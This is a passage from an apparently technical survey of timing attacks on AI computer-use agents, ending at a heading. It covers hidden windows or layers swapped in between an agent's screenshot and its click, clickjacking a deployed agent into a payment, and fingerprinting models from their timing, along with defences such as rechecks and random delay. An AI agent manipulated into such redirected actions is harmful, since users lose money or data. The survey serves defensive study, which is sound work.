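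Xu expects that an attacker who moved the window to suit each model would succeed nearly every time, but did not test this. The page attack supports the prediction. Its invisible layer covered the whole page, so the exact position of the click did not matter, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against each of the three models.

The window and page attacks used one checkout page, and their three "tasks" differed in details such as the label on the attacker's window. The 45 successes out of 45 are therefore stronger evidence that the mechanism is reliable than that it works on a wide range of pages. In a pilot test on icons in the desktop's dock, the window attack failed completely because the desktop always draws the dock above ordinary windows. An operating system can evidently protect a few controls this way, but buttons inside web pages don't have this protection.

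The full-screen results are harder to interpret because the agent may have seen the window before it chose its action. Xu's summary of the attacks lists the window as visible when the agent made its observation. Xu also tried a small banner in the corner and a dialog in the middle of the screen, and neither redirected any of Claude's clicks in 90 trials. The banner was too far from the target. With the dialog, the agent usually said that it could not proceed and did not click. But Xu describes the dialog as appearing only after the screenshot, so the agent should not have known that it was there. Some of these results may therefore come from what the agent saw, and those would not be evidence about timing.

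### What the desktop attacker gains

An obvious objection to Xu's study is that the attacker already runs a program in the user's session and so has little need to wait for an AI agent to click on something.

The details of the experiments strengthen this objection. In the window attack, the click lands on a window drawn by the attacker's own program. The window may be labelled as a transfer of $9,999, but clicking it only informs the program that someone has clicked. The program could have done whatever it does next without the click. In the page attack, the agent does submit a real form to the wrong address. However, the attacker must already be able to change the page to add the invisible layer, and an attacker who can do that could usually read the form or submit it directly.

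Neither the Android attack nor an attack by a hostile web page has this weakness. Qian and colleagues explain that an Android app without the necessary permissions has to work through another application, which is optional for a desktop attacker.

The objection does not apply to every desktop attack. Xu mentions browser extensions and compromised software components as possible entry points, and some of these have fewer rights than a full program. On a desktop that prevented applications from reading and operating each other's windows, an agent with permission to click anywhere would be as useful to an attacker as it is on a phone. Xu did not test such a case. The tests show that a model will click on a target that someone has replaced, but the attacker in them gains little that it did not already have.

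### Clickjacking people

Attackers were changing what people saw on screen to deceive them long before AI agents existed. In clickjacking, a web page tricks a visitor into clicking a control that belongs to another site or program. Usually the page hides the control, for example by placing an invisible Facebook "Like" button over a button that offers a free prize.

A less common method depends on timing. Ruderman (2004), in *Race conditions in security dialogs*, described pages that asked a visitor to type the word "only" and opened an installation dialog before the visitor had finished, so that the final "y" pressed the dialog's "Yes" button. Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues (2012), in *Clickjacking*, tested a version based on double-clicks. After the first click, the page placed a permission window for the visitor's Google account under the pointer, and the second click granted access. The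 attack succeeded with 47% of the participants, who were recruited online. Huang and colleagues compare such attacks to the time-of-check flaw in software, with a person in place of the program.

Qian and colleagues distinguish action rebinding from clickjacking. They say clickjacking deceives people about what is on the screen, while action rebinding leaves the agent's decision correct and changes the screen afterwards. This fits the hidden "Like" button but not the double-click attack, in which the person also makes a reasonable decision about a screen that then changes. Action rebinding uses the same idea, but is easier to carry out because its target is an agent.

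People need a few hundred milliseconds to react to a change on a screen, so an attacker has to know almost exactly when they will click. Attacks on people therefore use double-clicks, half-typed words and fast games, which all produce a click or keystroke at a predictable moment. An agent leaves a gap of several seconds before every action, so the attacker doesn't need a game to create one. People also keep watching the screen, and someone who tries to open a notes app and sees a shopping app instead will often stop in time, or at least wonder what happened.

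People watching the screen can still miss an attack. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina et al., 2025) tested an attack based on screen animations on 20 Android users, and all of them failed to notice at least one variant.

The usual defence for human users relies on them watching the screen. When a security dialog opens, its buttons are briefly disabled so that the user has time to see what has appeared. Mozilla's *File action dialog tampering* (2008) reports that the security researcher Michal Zalewski got round such a delay in Firefox by bringing the dialog back to the front just before a predictable click. Huang and colleagues report that users also complained about the unresponsive buttons.

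The same delay would do little to protect an agent that takes one screenshot and then decides what to do. The attacker could open the dialog early in the gap between screenshot and click, and the buttons would be working again by the time the click arrived. To prevent this, the delay would have to last longer than the whole gap, which could be ten seconds or more, and few people would put up with that. A shorter delay would help only if the agent used it to take another screenshot.

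### Deployed products and real attacks

The browser and Android studies tested open-source agents, and Xu used a research set-up. Jones, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested a commercial product, OpenAI's Operator, in *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. They built a blog page and aligned its entry button with a hidden payment form from another site. They then asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the only button it could see, which submitted the form in the user's logged-in session, and did not ask the user for confirmation. The payment was simulated. The team reported the problem to OpenAI, which has since introduced countermeasures.

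The test is good evidence that ordinary clickjacking worked on a deployed agent, but it does not show that a timing attack would work. Jones and colleagues attribute the result to a time-of-check flaw, because the agent plans from a static picture of a page that may have changed by the time it clicks. In the set-up they describe, however, the hidden form is already there when Operator looks at the page, so even an agent with no delay would have clicked on it.

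None of the three attack studies reports a timing attack on an agent outside the laboratory. Timing attacks on people were also slow to appear in practice, if they appeared at all. By 2012, attackers had used hidden "Like" and "Tweet" buttons to trick large numbers of users, and browser makers had already begun to defend against timing attacks, but Huang and colleagues knew of no attacker who had used one.

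## Predictable latency and random delay

An attacker who changes the screen during the gap usually cannot see when the agent takes its screenshot or when it is about to click. Qian and colleagues consider this a small obstacle because they found the latency of Android agents predictable. They argue that the gap lasts several seconds, that it stays about the same each time a given agent runs, that an outsider can measure it in advance, and that an app can time a change to fall inside it. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, write that the planning time of browser agents "varies randomly and is not observable to the attacker".

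Qian and colleagues' attacker can use the whole gap, which lasts between 4 and 15 seconds on average, while Jiang and colleagues' attacker has only the 0.13 seconds that remain when the agent's software checks the page for changes just before it clicks. An attacker needs far better information to hit the shorter window.

### How much the gap varies

Qian and colleagues call the gap stable, but their averages support this better for mobiagent, which took almost the same time on all three tasks, than for Mobile-Agent-v3, whose averages differed by more than four seconds across tasks. Averages also hide variation between trials. An average over ten trials varies only about a third as much as a single trial, and the attacker has to hit the gap in a single trial. Qian and colleagues do not report how much single trials varied.

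Xu reports that the standard deviation of desktop agents' latency was 55% of the mean over ten different tasks, but only 13% on one checkout page. An attacker who owns a checkout page and expects one particular click is closer to the second case. Even so, a single step can take far longer than usual. In one of Xu's later trials, an agent running Qwen3.6-plus took 35.2 seconds to act, and the attacker's window had closed itself by then.

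### What an outsider can learn

Qian and colleagues' attacker measures the latency beforehand on a similar phone. This is easy with the open-source agents they tested, but harder with a private agent or an unknown model.

Jiang and colleagues claim that planning time is unobservable, which conflicts with their own stress test. There, they allow that an attacker could probe the agent and estimate its range of planning times, which was 10 to 15 seconds in their set-up. A website can log when each click, scroll and keystroke arrives, so earlier steps leave a record, but the attacker cannot observe how long the current step will take.

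These records can even identify the model. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models answer questions on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon while a script in the page logged their actions, then trained a classifier to name the model from the log. The classifier's average F1 score across the models was between 73% and 79% on the four sets of tasks, where guessing would give about 7%. F1 combines how often the classifier's identifications are right with the share of each model's visits that it correctly identifies. The paper's headline figure of 96% is the score for the most recognisable model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of tasks.

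Timing contributed most to the identifications. The most useful features included the variation in intervals between events, the average time between clicks and the time before the first action. Each interval covers a full turn of the agent's loop, so it also includes any wait before the next screenshot. A site therefore learns the agent's general pace but not the exact length of the gap.

Lugoloobi and colleagues did not use their classifier to time an attack. It could help with one, though, since a site that recognised a model could look up how quickly that model had acted on earlier visits. The experiments suggest several limits on this:

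- The classifier needs time to work. Its average score was 27% after 10 events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, so a short visit might end before the site had identified the model.
- It depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the browser. With six models, a classifier trained on one harness did no better than guessing on another. Training on both harnesses restored the scores to between 74% and 81%.
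- It does not carry over well between websites. Classifiers trained on Wikipedia visits scored 30% on Amazon, and those trained on Amazon scored 26% on Wikipedia.

The software that runs the model on the server mattered less. With three models, a classifier that used only timing still scored 80 to 85% after a switch to different software. Lugoloobi and colleagues did not vary the hardware or the server's location, which could change the delays more.

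Timing measurements can also go out of date. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) measured how quickly four commercial models produced successive pieces of text, then checked the patterns over the following month. The patterns held for two Claude models but slowly became less useful for GPT-4 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they suddenly stopped working after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. These models are now old, and the delays measured were within a response, not between a screenshot and a click. But a change to a provider's servers could also make an attacker's estimate of the time between screenshot and click obsolete.

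### A long gap needs little prediction

This uncertainty does little to protect an agent if its gap lasts several seconds and nothing checks the screen before it clicks. The attacker needs to know only that the gap will last longer than it takes to make the change. Xu's attacks changed the screen one second after the screenshot, and the shortest gap in the ten desktop tasks was 3.18 seconds, so the change would have fallen inside every gap despite the large standard deviation. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the gap being stable, as long as even the short gaps are long enough.

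The harder part for an attacker may be knowing when the gap begins. Xu's test software timed the change from the recorded moment of the screenshot, which a real attacker would have to infer. If the change comes too early, the agent sees the new screen and can respond to it. On Android, the malicious app can count from the moment the agent opens it. Qian and colleagues found that agents took their screenshot between 0.1 and 3.8 seconds later on average, depending mainly on the agent. An error of a few tenths of a second matters little when the gap lasts at least four seconds.

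### The chance of hitting a short window

If the agent's software checks the page just before clicking and cancels the action when the page has changed, the attacker has to make the change in the residual window between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues use a simple model to calculate the attacker's chance of succeeding.

Let *R* be the time from the agent's observation to the check, and suppose that it is equally likely to take any value between *a* and *b*. Let *w* be the length of the residual window. A change at time *t* after the observation succeeds if it comes after the check but before the click:

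*R* ≤ *t* ≤ *R* + *w*, or equivalently *t* − *w* ≤ *R* ≤ *t*.

The attacker therefore succeeds if *R* falls in a particular interval of length *w*. Since *R* is spread evenly over a range of length *b* − *a*, the best possible chance is

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

when *w* is shorter than the range. If *w* is at least as long as the range, a well-chosen *t* always succeeds. With a residual window of 0.13 seconds and planning times between 10 and 15 seconds, the best chance is 0.13/5, or 2.6%.

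Jiang and colleagues then tried each of two strategies 1,000 times. Changing the page at a fixed time succeeded twice, and changing it at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded three times. The model predicts about 26 successes for either strategy, a rate of about 2.6%. Chance cannot explain such a large difference, since the 95% confidence intervals for the measured rates end at 0.7% and 0.9%.

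Jiang and colleagues note that real planning times have no strict limits and that the residual window varies, but they do not explain why the attacks succeeded so rarely. The random strategy covers the whole estimated range evenly, so it should succeed about 2.6% of the time however the planning times are distributed within that range. Either most planning times fell outside the range, or the usable window was much shorter than 0.13 seconds. A window of about 0.015 seconds would fit the three successes.

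The low rates are encouraging, but the rate could be higher than 2.6% for other agents. An even spread of planning times is roughly the best case for the defender, because if the times cluster around one value, the attacker can aim for it. If an agent's planning times followed a bell curve with the standard deviation of 0.52 seconds that Xu measured on the checkout page, an attacker who knew the curve could hit a 0.13-second window about 10% of the time. This estimate combines measurements from two different systems, so it shows only how much the variation matters.

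An attacker may also get many attempts. At the measured rates, an attacker could expect about one success in every 400 visits by agents to a site. Some failures would be noticed, however, because Jiang and colleagues' software stops the action and alerts the user when a change arrives before the check.

### Adding random delay before an action

If variation in the planning time protects the agent, its developers could add more by making the agent wait for a random time before the check. This random variation in timing is called jitter. (Shuffling the order of tool results is a separate defence, aimed at the reordering attack that Moafi and Vashagh describe.) None of the browser, Android or desktop studies tested jitter against a change of screen, so what follows is inferred from Jiang and colleagues' model.

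The table shows an attacker's best chance of hitting a 0.13-second residual window, assuming the attacker knows how the planning time and the added delay vary. The added delay is equally likely to take any value up to its maximum.

| Variation in planning time | Added random delay | Average extra wait | Attacker's best chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread over 5 s | None | None | 2.6% |
| Even spread over 5 s | Up to 5 s | 2.5 s | 2.6% |
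| Even spread over 5 s | Up to 10 s | 5 s | 1.3% |
| Bell curve, SD 0.52 s | None | None | 10% |
| Bell curve, SD 0.52 s | Up to 5 s | 2.5 s | 2.6% |
| Bell curve, SD 0.52 s | Up to 10 s | 5 s | 1.3% |

A random delay helps most when the agent's own timing is regular. For the agent whose timing follows a bell curve, a random delay of up to five seconds cuts the attacker's best chance by about three quarters. The same delay doesn't reduce that chance for the agent whose planning time already varies evenly over five seconds. The total wait then ranges over ten seconds, but it falls near the middle more often than near the ends, just as two dice add up to seven more often than to two or twelve. An attacker who aims for the middle therefore does as well as before.

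Reducing the risk further would slow the agent considerably and make more of its actions fail. To halve the risk from 2.6% to 1.3%, the agent has to wait an average of five extra seconds before every action, which adds two and a half minutes to a 30-step task. The longer wait also makes it miss more deadlines, such as the expiry of a login code, and gives the page more time to change for reasons unrelated to an attack. If relevant changes occurred at random once a minute on average, the chance of one during planning would rise from about 19% to 25%, and each would make the check cancel an action.

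The random delay has to come before the check. There it makes the residual window between the check and the click harder to predict without making it longer, and the check can still catch changes that occur during the delay. Adding a second between the check and the click would extend the window from 0.13 to 1.13 seconds and raise the attacker's best chance from 2.6% to about 23%. A random delay averaging one second at that point would carry about the same risk. If a user has to approve an action, the check should likewise come after the approval.

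Random delay does little to protect an agent that doesn't recheck the screen before clicking, wherever the delay is added. A change that appears soon after the agent reads the screen usually stays there until the click, so waiting longer only gives the attacker more time.

The calculations also assume that the attacker cannot detect when the check takes place. If a page could detect the check, it could respond to it directly, and a random wait beforehand would make no difference.

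### Random delay as a way to hide information

Random delay can also be used to hide what an agent's timing reveals. When Lugoloobi and colleagues added random delays between the agents' actions, a classifier trained on visits without added delays became much worse at identifying the models. It recovered most of its accuracy after they retrained it on visits with delays. The retrained classifier relied more on what the agents did, such as where they clicked and how often they followed links or pressed keys like Enter and Tab, but it also used the variation in timing that remained.

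A second defence failed in the same way. Lugoloobi and colleagues told four models to follow a fixed shopping procedure, which lowered the classifier's score from 92% to 44%. After retraining on visits that followed the procedure, the classifier scored 96%. Both defences may still inconvenience a site that doesn't know about them or can't collect new examples. Collecting the original examples took about three days and cost $2,890 in commercial model fees, while training the classifier took about three seconds.

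These results do not show that jitter would fail against a change of screen. A classifier can use clues other than timing, and it can combine dozens of delays from one visit, which averages out much of the randomness, whereas an attacker aiming at the residual window has to predict one particular delay. Knowing exactly how the delays vary does not reveal the next one, and the figures in the table already assume this knowledge.

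Language models leak information through timing even when no agent is involved. Carlini and Nasr studied an eavesdropper who can see when encrypted packets pass between a user and a model but cannot read them. The timing is informative because some methods generate easy text faster. In one, speculative decoding, a small model drafts several words and a larger model checks them together. The words arrive quickly if the larger model accepts the draft, and more slowly if it has to produce a replacement.

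On open-source systems, Carlini and Nasr could tell medical questions from programming questions with 89.5 to 99.8% accuracy after several exchanges. On the ChatGPT website, they were about 80% accurate from a single message. About half the time, they could also identify which of ten languages the user was writing in.

The leak grew as OpenAI made its models faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 took the same time on easy and hard requests, while the April 2024 version answered easy ones twice as fast. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) makes the general point that such optimisations tie response time to the input, which gives an observer more information.

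One of these optimisations is prompt caching, in which a server stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when another request starts with the same text. The second request then finishes sooner, so a customer who shares the cache could test whether someone else had recently sent that text. Commercial providers therefore keep separate caches for different accounts or organisations, according to *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). This does not separate people who share an account, such as a reseller's customers.

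Some proposed defences keep a shared cache but delay the faster response so that it looks normal. Sun and Xiao found that this is not enough, because the requests waiting behind it also finish sooner. In one test, reusing 1,024 tokens (the units of text a model processes) made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. By timing such requests, an attacker could almost always tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache when the server was running at up to half its capacity. The attacker's advantage, which is the rate of correct "cached" answers minus the rate of false ones, was at least 0.98 under these conditions.

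Small random delays barely affected this attack. With 20 milliseconds of noise, a level proposed in earlier work, the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98. To reduce it to 0.1, Sun and Xiao had to delay each response by 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on average, or 9 to 16 times the time saved by the cache. With delays that long, a provider would do better to stop sharing the cache.

Carlini and Nasr recommend sending output at a constant rate. If the server sends one token every 80 milliseconds, and an empty message when no token is ready, the timing no longer depends on the content. In their tests, this delayed each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds and increased traffic by less than 10%.

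A constant delay would be a poor choice for an agent's clicks, however. If an agent always acted exactly 15 seconds after its screenshot, a website would learn nothing about the model's speed, but it could predict when the residual window would open. In Jiang and colleagues' model, *b* − *a* would be zero, and an attacker who knew when the agent had taken its screenshot could hit the window every time.

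## Checking the screen again just before acting

Random delay makes it harder to predict when a check will happen, but the check itself provides most of the protection. A pre-execution check compares the current state with the one the agent observed, and cancels the action if they differ in a way that matters. It needs no new decision from the main model, so it can run in a fraction of a second. Deciding which differences matter is harder, and published designs do it in different ways.

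### Recording changes while the model plans

Jiang and colleagues' browser defence attaches two monitors, both made from standard browser features, as soon as the agent captures the page. One records changes to the page's structure, such as elements that appear or disappear, new text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does. The other records changes in the size of visible elements, which can reveal a shift in layout when the structure stays the same. The monitors are designed to ignore cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour.

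The monitors run while the model plans. Once the model has chosen an action, the software checks the record for changes. If there are none, it sends the action to the page. If there are any, it cancels the action and alerts the user. On the ticket page, a fare increase would appear in the record as new text, so the agent would not click "Buy".

Jiang and colleagues added this defence to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 of their test cases, and ran each case ten times. With the defence, the agent failed none of them. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds per action. They also tried adding a warning about page updates to the agent's standing instructions, but the agent still failed all 14 cases. A warning can make the model more cautious about what it sees, but the model still decides from the old capture.

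A window of 0.13 seconds remains for two reasons. The software sends the check and the click to the browser as separate commands. The browser also reports changes to the monitors with a slight delay, so a very recent change may be missing from the record.

Every test case involved a change that made the planned action wrong, so stopping was always the right response. Jiang and colleagues did not measure how often the defence would stop a correct action, or how many tasks the agent could still finish. On CoinMarketCap, where prices change every few seconds, an agent that plans for ten seconds would find a change in the record almost every time, and might never report a price.

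### Three comparisons on a desktop

Monitors inside a web page cannot detect a window that another program draws over the browser. Xu's desktop defence, called PUSV, therefore works from screenshots. Just before a click, it takes a new screenshot and makes three comparisons, any of which can cancel the click:

- **Click area.** It compares a square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click in the old and new screenshots. It cancels the click if their structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images, is below 0.92.
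- **Rest of the screen.** It cancels the click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside that square have changed noticeably in brightness.
- **Window list.** It looks for windows that have opened since the first screenshot and have words such as "security" or "alert" in their titles.

The table shows what stopped the clicks of an agent running Claude Opus 4.6, with 45 trials for each attack.

| Attack | Stopped by click area | Stopped by rest of screen | Not stopped |
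|---|---|---|---|
| Window over the order button | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Window over the full screen | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Dialog in the middle of the screen | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Banner in the corner | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Invisible layer in the page | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Checking the window list added nothing in these trials. That check alone would have caught the dialog, but comparing the rest of the screen caught it too. The window list check missed the window over the order button because that window was already open, though hidden, when the agent took its screenshot.

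Xu treats the full-screen window, the dialog and the banner as variants of one attack, and reports that the defence intercepted this attack and the window over the order button in all 180 trials. But half of those trials used the dialog or the banner, which had redirected no clicks even without the defence, so intercepting them prevented no misdirected clicks.

The defence worked about as well with GPT-4o and Qwen3.6-plus. It missed once, when the full-screen window had already closed itself before a very slow agent acted. Comparing two screenshots cannot reveal a change that appears and disappears between them, but such a change no longer affects where the click lands. Jiang and colleagues' monitors would still record the change and stop the action.

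The check sometimes only narrowly detected the window over the order button. Xu chose the threshold of 0.92 after measuring similarities of 0.54 and 0.63 during attacks, which seemed to leave plenty of room. But the similarity reached 0.89 in at least one later trial, and lowering the threshold below that to reduce false alarms would have let the attack through.

The defence intercepted about 0% of clicks against the invisible layer. The two screenshots look the same, so comparing them cannot help. An unrelated animation in the browser triggered the only interception. Xu suggests also comparing the page's structure but did not build this check. Jiang and colleagues' monitors already check the page's structure, but neither study tested them against this attack.

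### How often a check stops a harmless click

Xu ran 30 trials without an attacker and had no false alarms. With so few trials, the true rate could be as high as about 11% per click (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The trials with the invisible layer give further evidence, because the defence could not detect that attack, so any stop was accidental. Each of the three models had one such stop in 45 trials, a rate of about 2%. If that rate held for every click and false alarms were independent, about half of all 30-step tasks would be interrupted at least once.

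Xu's desktop also had little on it that moved. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, the 0.2% limit is about 4,100 pixels, or a square 64 pixels wide. A chat notification or an animated advertisement could easily exceed that, wherever it appeared.

Abrich (2026), in *Screenshots Are Not State*, gives the general formula for how these errors add up. If a check wrongly stops a harmless step with probability *ε*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop in *T* steps is

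1 − (1 − *ε*)^*T*.

If a check wrongly stops 5% of steps, a 25-step run has a 72% chance of at least one false stop. Abrich had a vision model judge every step of 63 successful desktop runs, and it wrongly stopped all 63. The model was judging whether each step looked right, which is harder than comparing two screenshots, but false stops accumulate in the same way.

Remote desktops also make this check harder, because they send the screen as compressed video. In 105 runs over remote desktop, Abrich's software never saved anything to the wrong record, but it stopped unnecessarily 40 times. Some of these stops came from shifts of one or two pixels, and others from a text cursor or an image that had not yet settled.

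An agent that stopped at every change would stop much more often on live pages. Su and colleagues counted about five stale steps in one agent's average task, and a strict check would have interrupted the agent at each one, though many were apparently harmless.

An attacker can exploit this sensitivity by changing something harmless on a web page during every gap, so that the agent never finishes. On a desktop, any program that can show a notification could do the same. For a payment, a cancelled click is usually better than a wrong one, but Jiang and colleagues count preventing a task from finishing among the attacker's goals, and their defence makes that easier. If alerts are frequent, users might also ignore them or switch the defence off. Jiang and colleagues advise web designers to keep buttons in place and advertisements away from them, which would help on cooperative sites but not on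 hostile ones.

### Checking only the steps that commit something

Abrich's software, CommitJIT, checks only the steps that change something lasting, such as submitting a form, saving a record or sending a message. According to Abrich, a typical office task has 15 to 60 actions but only one to three of these steps. If each check had a 5% chance of stopping the agent wrongly, three checks would cause a false stop in 14% of tasks.

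In a test on 120 recorded desktop runs, the visual check initially stopped all 63 good runs by mistake. Moving the check to the commits and adjusting it to each application's normal appearance cut these false stops to 11, but this version recognised only 15 of the 57 failed runs. Many of those failures involved files, mail folders or settings that were not on the screen.

Abrich argues that skipping the checks on steps other than commits loses no protection against errors in stored data, since only commits change that data. That holds if a harmless click stays harmless, but a timing attack can turn one into a commit, as when Qian and colleagues made a tap meant to open a new note land on a purchase button. Software that classed the tap as harmless would not have checked it. An agent exposed to such attacks would still need a quick check of the target before every click, and could save the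 slower checks for commits.

Even when an agent makes few checks, caution can reduce the number of tasks it completes without help. In 52 runs of hospital administration tasks, CommitJIT's strict settings reduced silent errors, in which the agent reports success but the result is wrong, from 32 to 1. They also reduced the number of tasks completed correctly without human help from 20 to 6. The software referred 45 runs to a person, although 17 of them had gone well. The errors were ordinary mistakes rather than the result of attacks, and the checks covered far more than changes of screen, so the figures show only how large the trade-off can be.

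### Updating the action instead of stopping

Chronotope, the controller Chen and Wang used to speed up an agent's responses, also tries to repair outdated actions. It monitors the screen while the model plans. When the model proposes an action, the controller checks whether the operation still makes sense. If only a detail is out of date, such as the position of a click or the digits of a code, the controller replaces it. If the operation itself is wrong, the controller requests a new decision from the model.

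They compared this with keeping the original action and with rerunning the model on a newer screenshot. Each figure is the number of successes in 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| Change during planning | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
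| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | Not reported | 100 |

Running the model again works when the screen changes once and then settles. It fails when the screen keeps moving, because it delays the action by up to 6.1 seconds, and the new decision goes out of date in that time too. When the movement was 2 pixels a second, running the model again turned a success into a failure. An update, by comparison, took about a thousandth of a second.

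If a defence stops the agent at every change and the agent plans again after each stop, a page that keeps changing can delay it indefinitely. Updating the action instead avoids this, provided the controller can recognise what has changed.

That condition is easier to meet in these tasks than on an ordinary website. Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each task, for example to find the balloon or read the new code. A general controller would need to tell which parts of a decision still hold. They suggest that another model could do this, but running it repeatedly would bring back some of the delay. The method's success also depends on the agent's model. With UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating raised the success rate on a faster balloon from 0% to only 69%.

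### When an attacker made the change

Chen and Wang did not test their controller against an attacker. In their tasks, the newest state is correct by definition. A balloon that has drifted is still the same balloon, and the agent should type whichever login code is current.

A controller that updates only the position of the click would not protect the user from a change in fare. Suppose the user's limit is 50 euros, and the fare rises from 45 to 70 euros while the "Buy" button stays in place. The controller would leave the click unchanged, and the agent would pay 70 euros. To be safe, the controller would have to check the new fare against the limit and ask for a new decision if the fare exceeded it.

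An attacker who owns the page could have shown the agent the newest version from the start, so following that version need not be more dangerous than observing the page for the first time. The added risk arises because a quick update skips most of the judgement that a fresh decision would include, such as comparing the price with the limit or noticing that a request looks suspicious.

On a phone or desktop, the attacker may also change which app the target belongs to. An updater that identifies a button by its appearance could find an imitation in another app. The updater therefore has to get the identity of the app and the element from the operating system or browser, since the attacker controls what the button looks like.

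Updating an action is safest when the target has moved and the software can confirm that it is still the same element in the same page or app. If a price, recipient or other relevant value has changed, the agent needs to make a new decision. If the software can't confirm the target's identity, it should stop. Chronotope could support such a rule because its update step may leave a detail unresolved when the evidence is insufficient, in which case it doesn't send the action. It can't correct for changes that occur after the action is final, so a window for attack remains here as well.

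### Freezing the page or attaching a condition

Closing the remaining window requires help from the browser. Jiang and colleagues proposed two features that would join the check and the action, but did not build either.

One option is for the browser to briefly freeze part of the page, such as the area around the button, while the agent's software checks it and clicks. During that time, scripts could not move the button, alter it or place anything over it. The rest of the page would keep working.

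The other is an action with a precondition. The agent's software would send the click together with a description of what must still be true, such as the button's identity and position. The browser would click only if the description still matched, and would otherwise return an error so that the agent could look again. For the ticket agent, the description could include the displayed fare. Changes to the clock or the advertisements would not block the click, but the software would need a way to identify which details the decision depended on.

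*Open-source browser for AI agents (~90% on Mind2Web)* (theredsix, 2026) presented a more drastic version of the freeze. It uses a modified Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, to freeze a page's JavaScript after each action while the model decides. The score in the title comes from a benchmark of ordinary web tasks and does not measure resistance to attacks. Chromium's own developer tools have a related function for automated testing, which can pause a page's virtual time, the clock that its scripts run on.

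Data on the server can change while the page is frozen. The railway can raise the fare while the page still shows 45 euros, and a login code can expire while it remains on the screen. Only the server can guarantee the price the agent saw, and for that the purchase request would have to include a maximum price.

### A check in Chromium

Chromium 139 (2025) already had a form of pre-execution check, in the file *page_tool.h*, before Jiang and colleagues published their defence. In the current agent code (Chromium, 2025), the browser runs the check just before each action. If the check fails, the browser records "TOCTOU Check Failed", returns an error and does not carry out the action.

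Chromium mainly checks the target of the action. It keeps the page content from the agent's last observation. For a click at a screen position, it looks up which element was there and which frame contained it. (A frame is a separately loaded part of a page, such as an embedded advertisement.) If the position now belongs to a different frame, the browser rejects the click. Otherwise, it sends the click to the process that runs the page, along with the identity and position of the element the agent saw. That process can then detect whether the element is missing, covered or no longer where the click will land.

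This check is similar to the action with a precondition that Jiang and colleagues propose. It should cause far fewer false stops than monitoring the whole page, because changes elsewhere on the page do not trigger a stop. However, it gives little protection against a price change. The description covers the element's identity and position but not the fare beside it, so the ticket agent could still buy at 70 euros.

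Chromium's developers also acknowledge in a code comment that the browser can't perform the check without an earlier observation to compare with. Chromium records how often the check succeeds, but the code doesn't include the results, so we can't tell from it how many attacks or harmless clicks the check stops.

After many actions, Chromium also waits for the page to settle before it takes the next observation. This should prevent some of the problems Aggarwal and colleagues had with screenshots taken too early.

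Such checks are useful even without an attacker. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 88 of 335 failures to information about the screen that was nonexistent, out of date or matched to the wrong target. It recommends that tools compare this information with the live interface before passing it to the agent.

### Checking after the action

A post-execution check examines the result of an action once it has taken effect. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a language model could compare the result with what the agent intended, and have the agent plan again if the two don't match. They did not test this, and they warn that the model's judgement could vary from run to run. The check would also need another observation and another model call for every action. Xu estimates that a call to a second model takes about 5 seconds. At that rate, the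 extra calls would add two and a half minutes to a 30-step task.

*EchoPath* (2026) uses a check of this kind, in which a model compares screenshots from before and after each action and classifies the step as succeeded, progressed, pending or blocked. "Pending" is for operations that seem unfinished, since a slow page could look like a failed action if checked too soon.

But a screenshot may not show the damage. In Jiang and colleagues' ticket test, comparing screenshots would not have revealed the overpayment, because the next page omitted the price. The information has to come from elsewhere, such as the order record. The verifier in *VeriCUA* (2026) can inspect the recorded screenshots, take a new one, and read saved files and databases. CommitJIT first looks for a confirmation on the screen, and can then reopen the saved record or read it in a separate session.

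Agents often miss errors even when they check. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) found 581 runs in which the agent reported that it had finished but the saved file was wrong. In 569 of these, the agent had made some check, and in 416 it had read the file back independently. The audit covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how many errors the checks caught. It does show that an agent can read the result and still miss an error if it fails to recognise what is wrong or looks at the wrong part.

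A check after the action also comes too late to prevent it. A user may be able to cancel a ticket, but can't take back a text message that someone has read. The check can still prevent further harm if the agent responds to a wrong result appropriately, for example by stopping or asking the user. Some Android agents went back to the malicious app after a redirected tap, and detecting the wrong result would have helped them only if they had done one of these before tapping again.

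## Changes between two tool calls

An agent that works through tool calls, rather than by clicking on a screen, can also act on information that has gone out of date. Suppose a user asks an agent to book an hour with a colleague tomorrow afternoon. The agent calls one tool to read the colleague's calendar, sees that three o'clock is free, and calls another to create the meeting. If someone else books three o'clock between the two calls, the two meetings clash.

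Jiang and colleagues separate this case from their browser attacks, which take place within one turn of the agent's loop. The gap between two tool calls spans more than one turn and can last much longer. An agent may read a file at the start of a task, make a dozen other calls, and change the file at the end. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the result of the first read stays in the model's context throughout, and that the model treats it as current until it reads the file again or is told of a change.

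A tool call has an advantage over a click because it specifies the calendar and the hour explicitly and can include a condition, such as booking the hour only if it is still free. The calendar service can then check the condition as it makes the booking.

### TOCTOU-Bench

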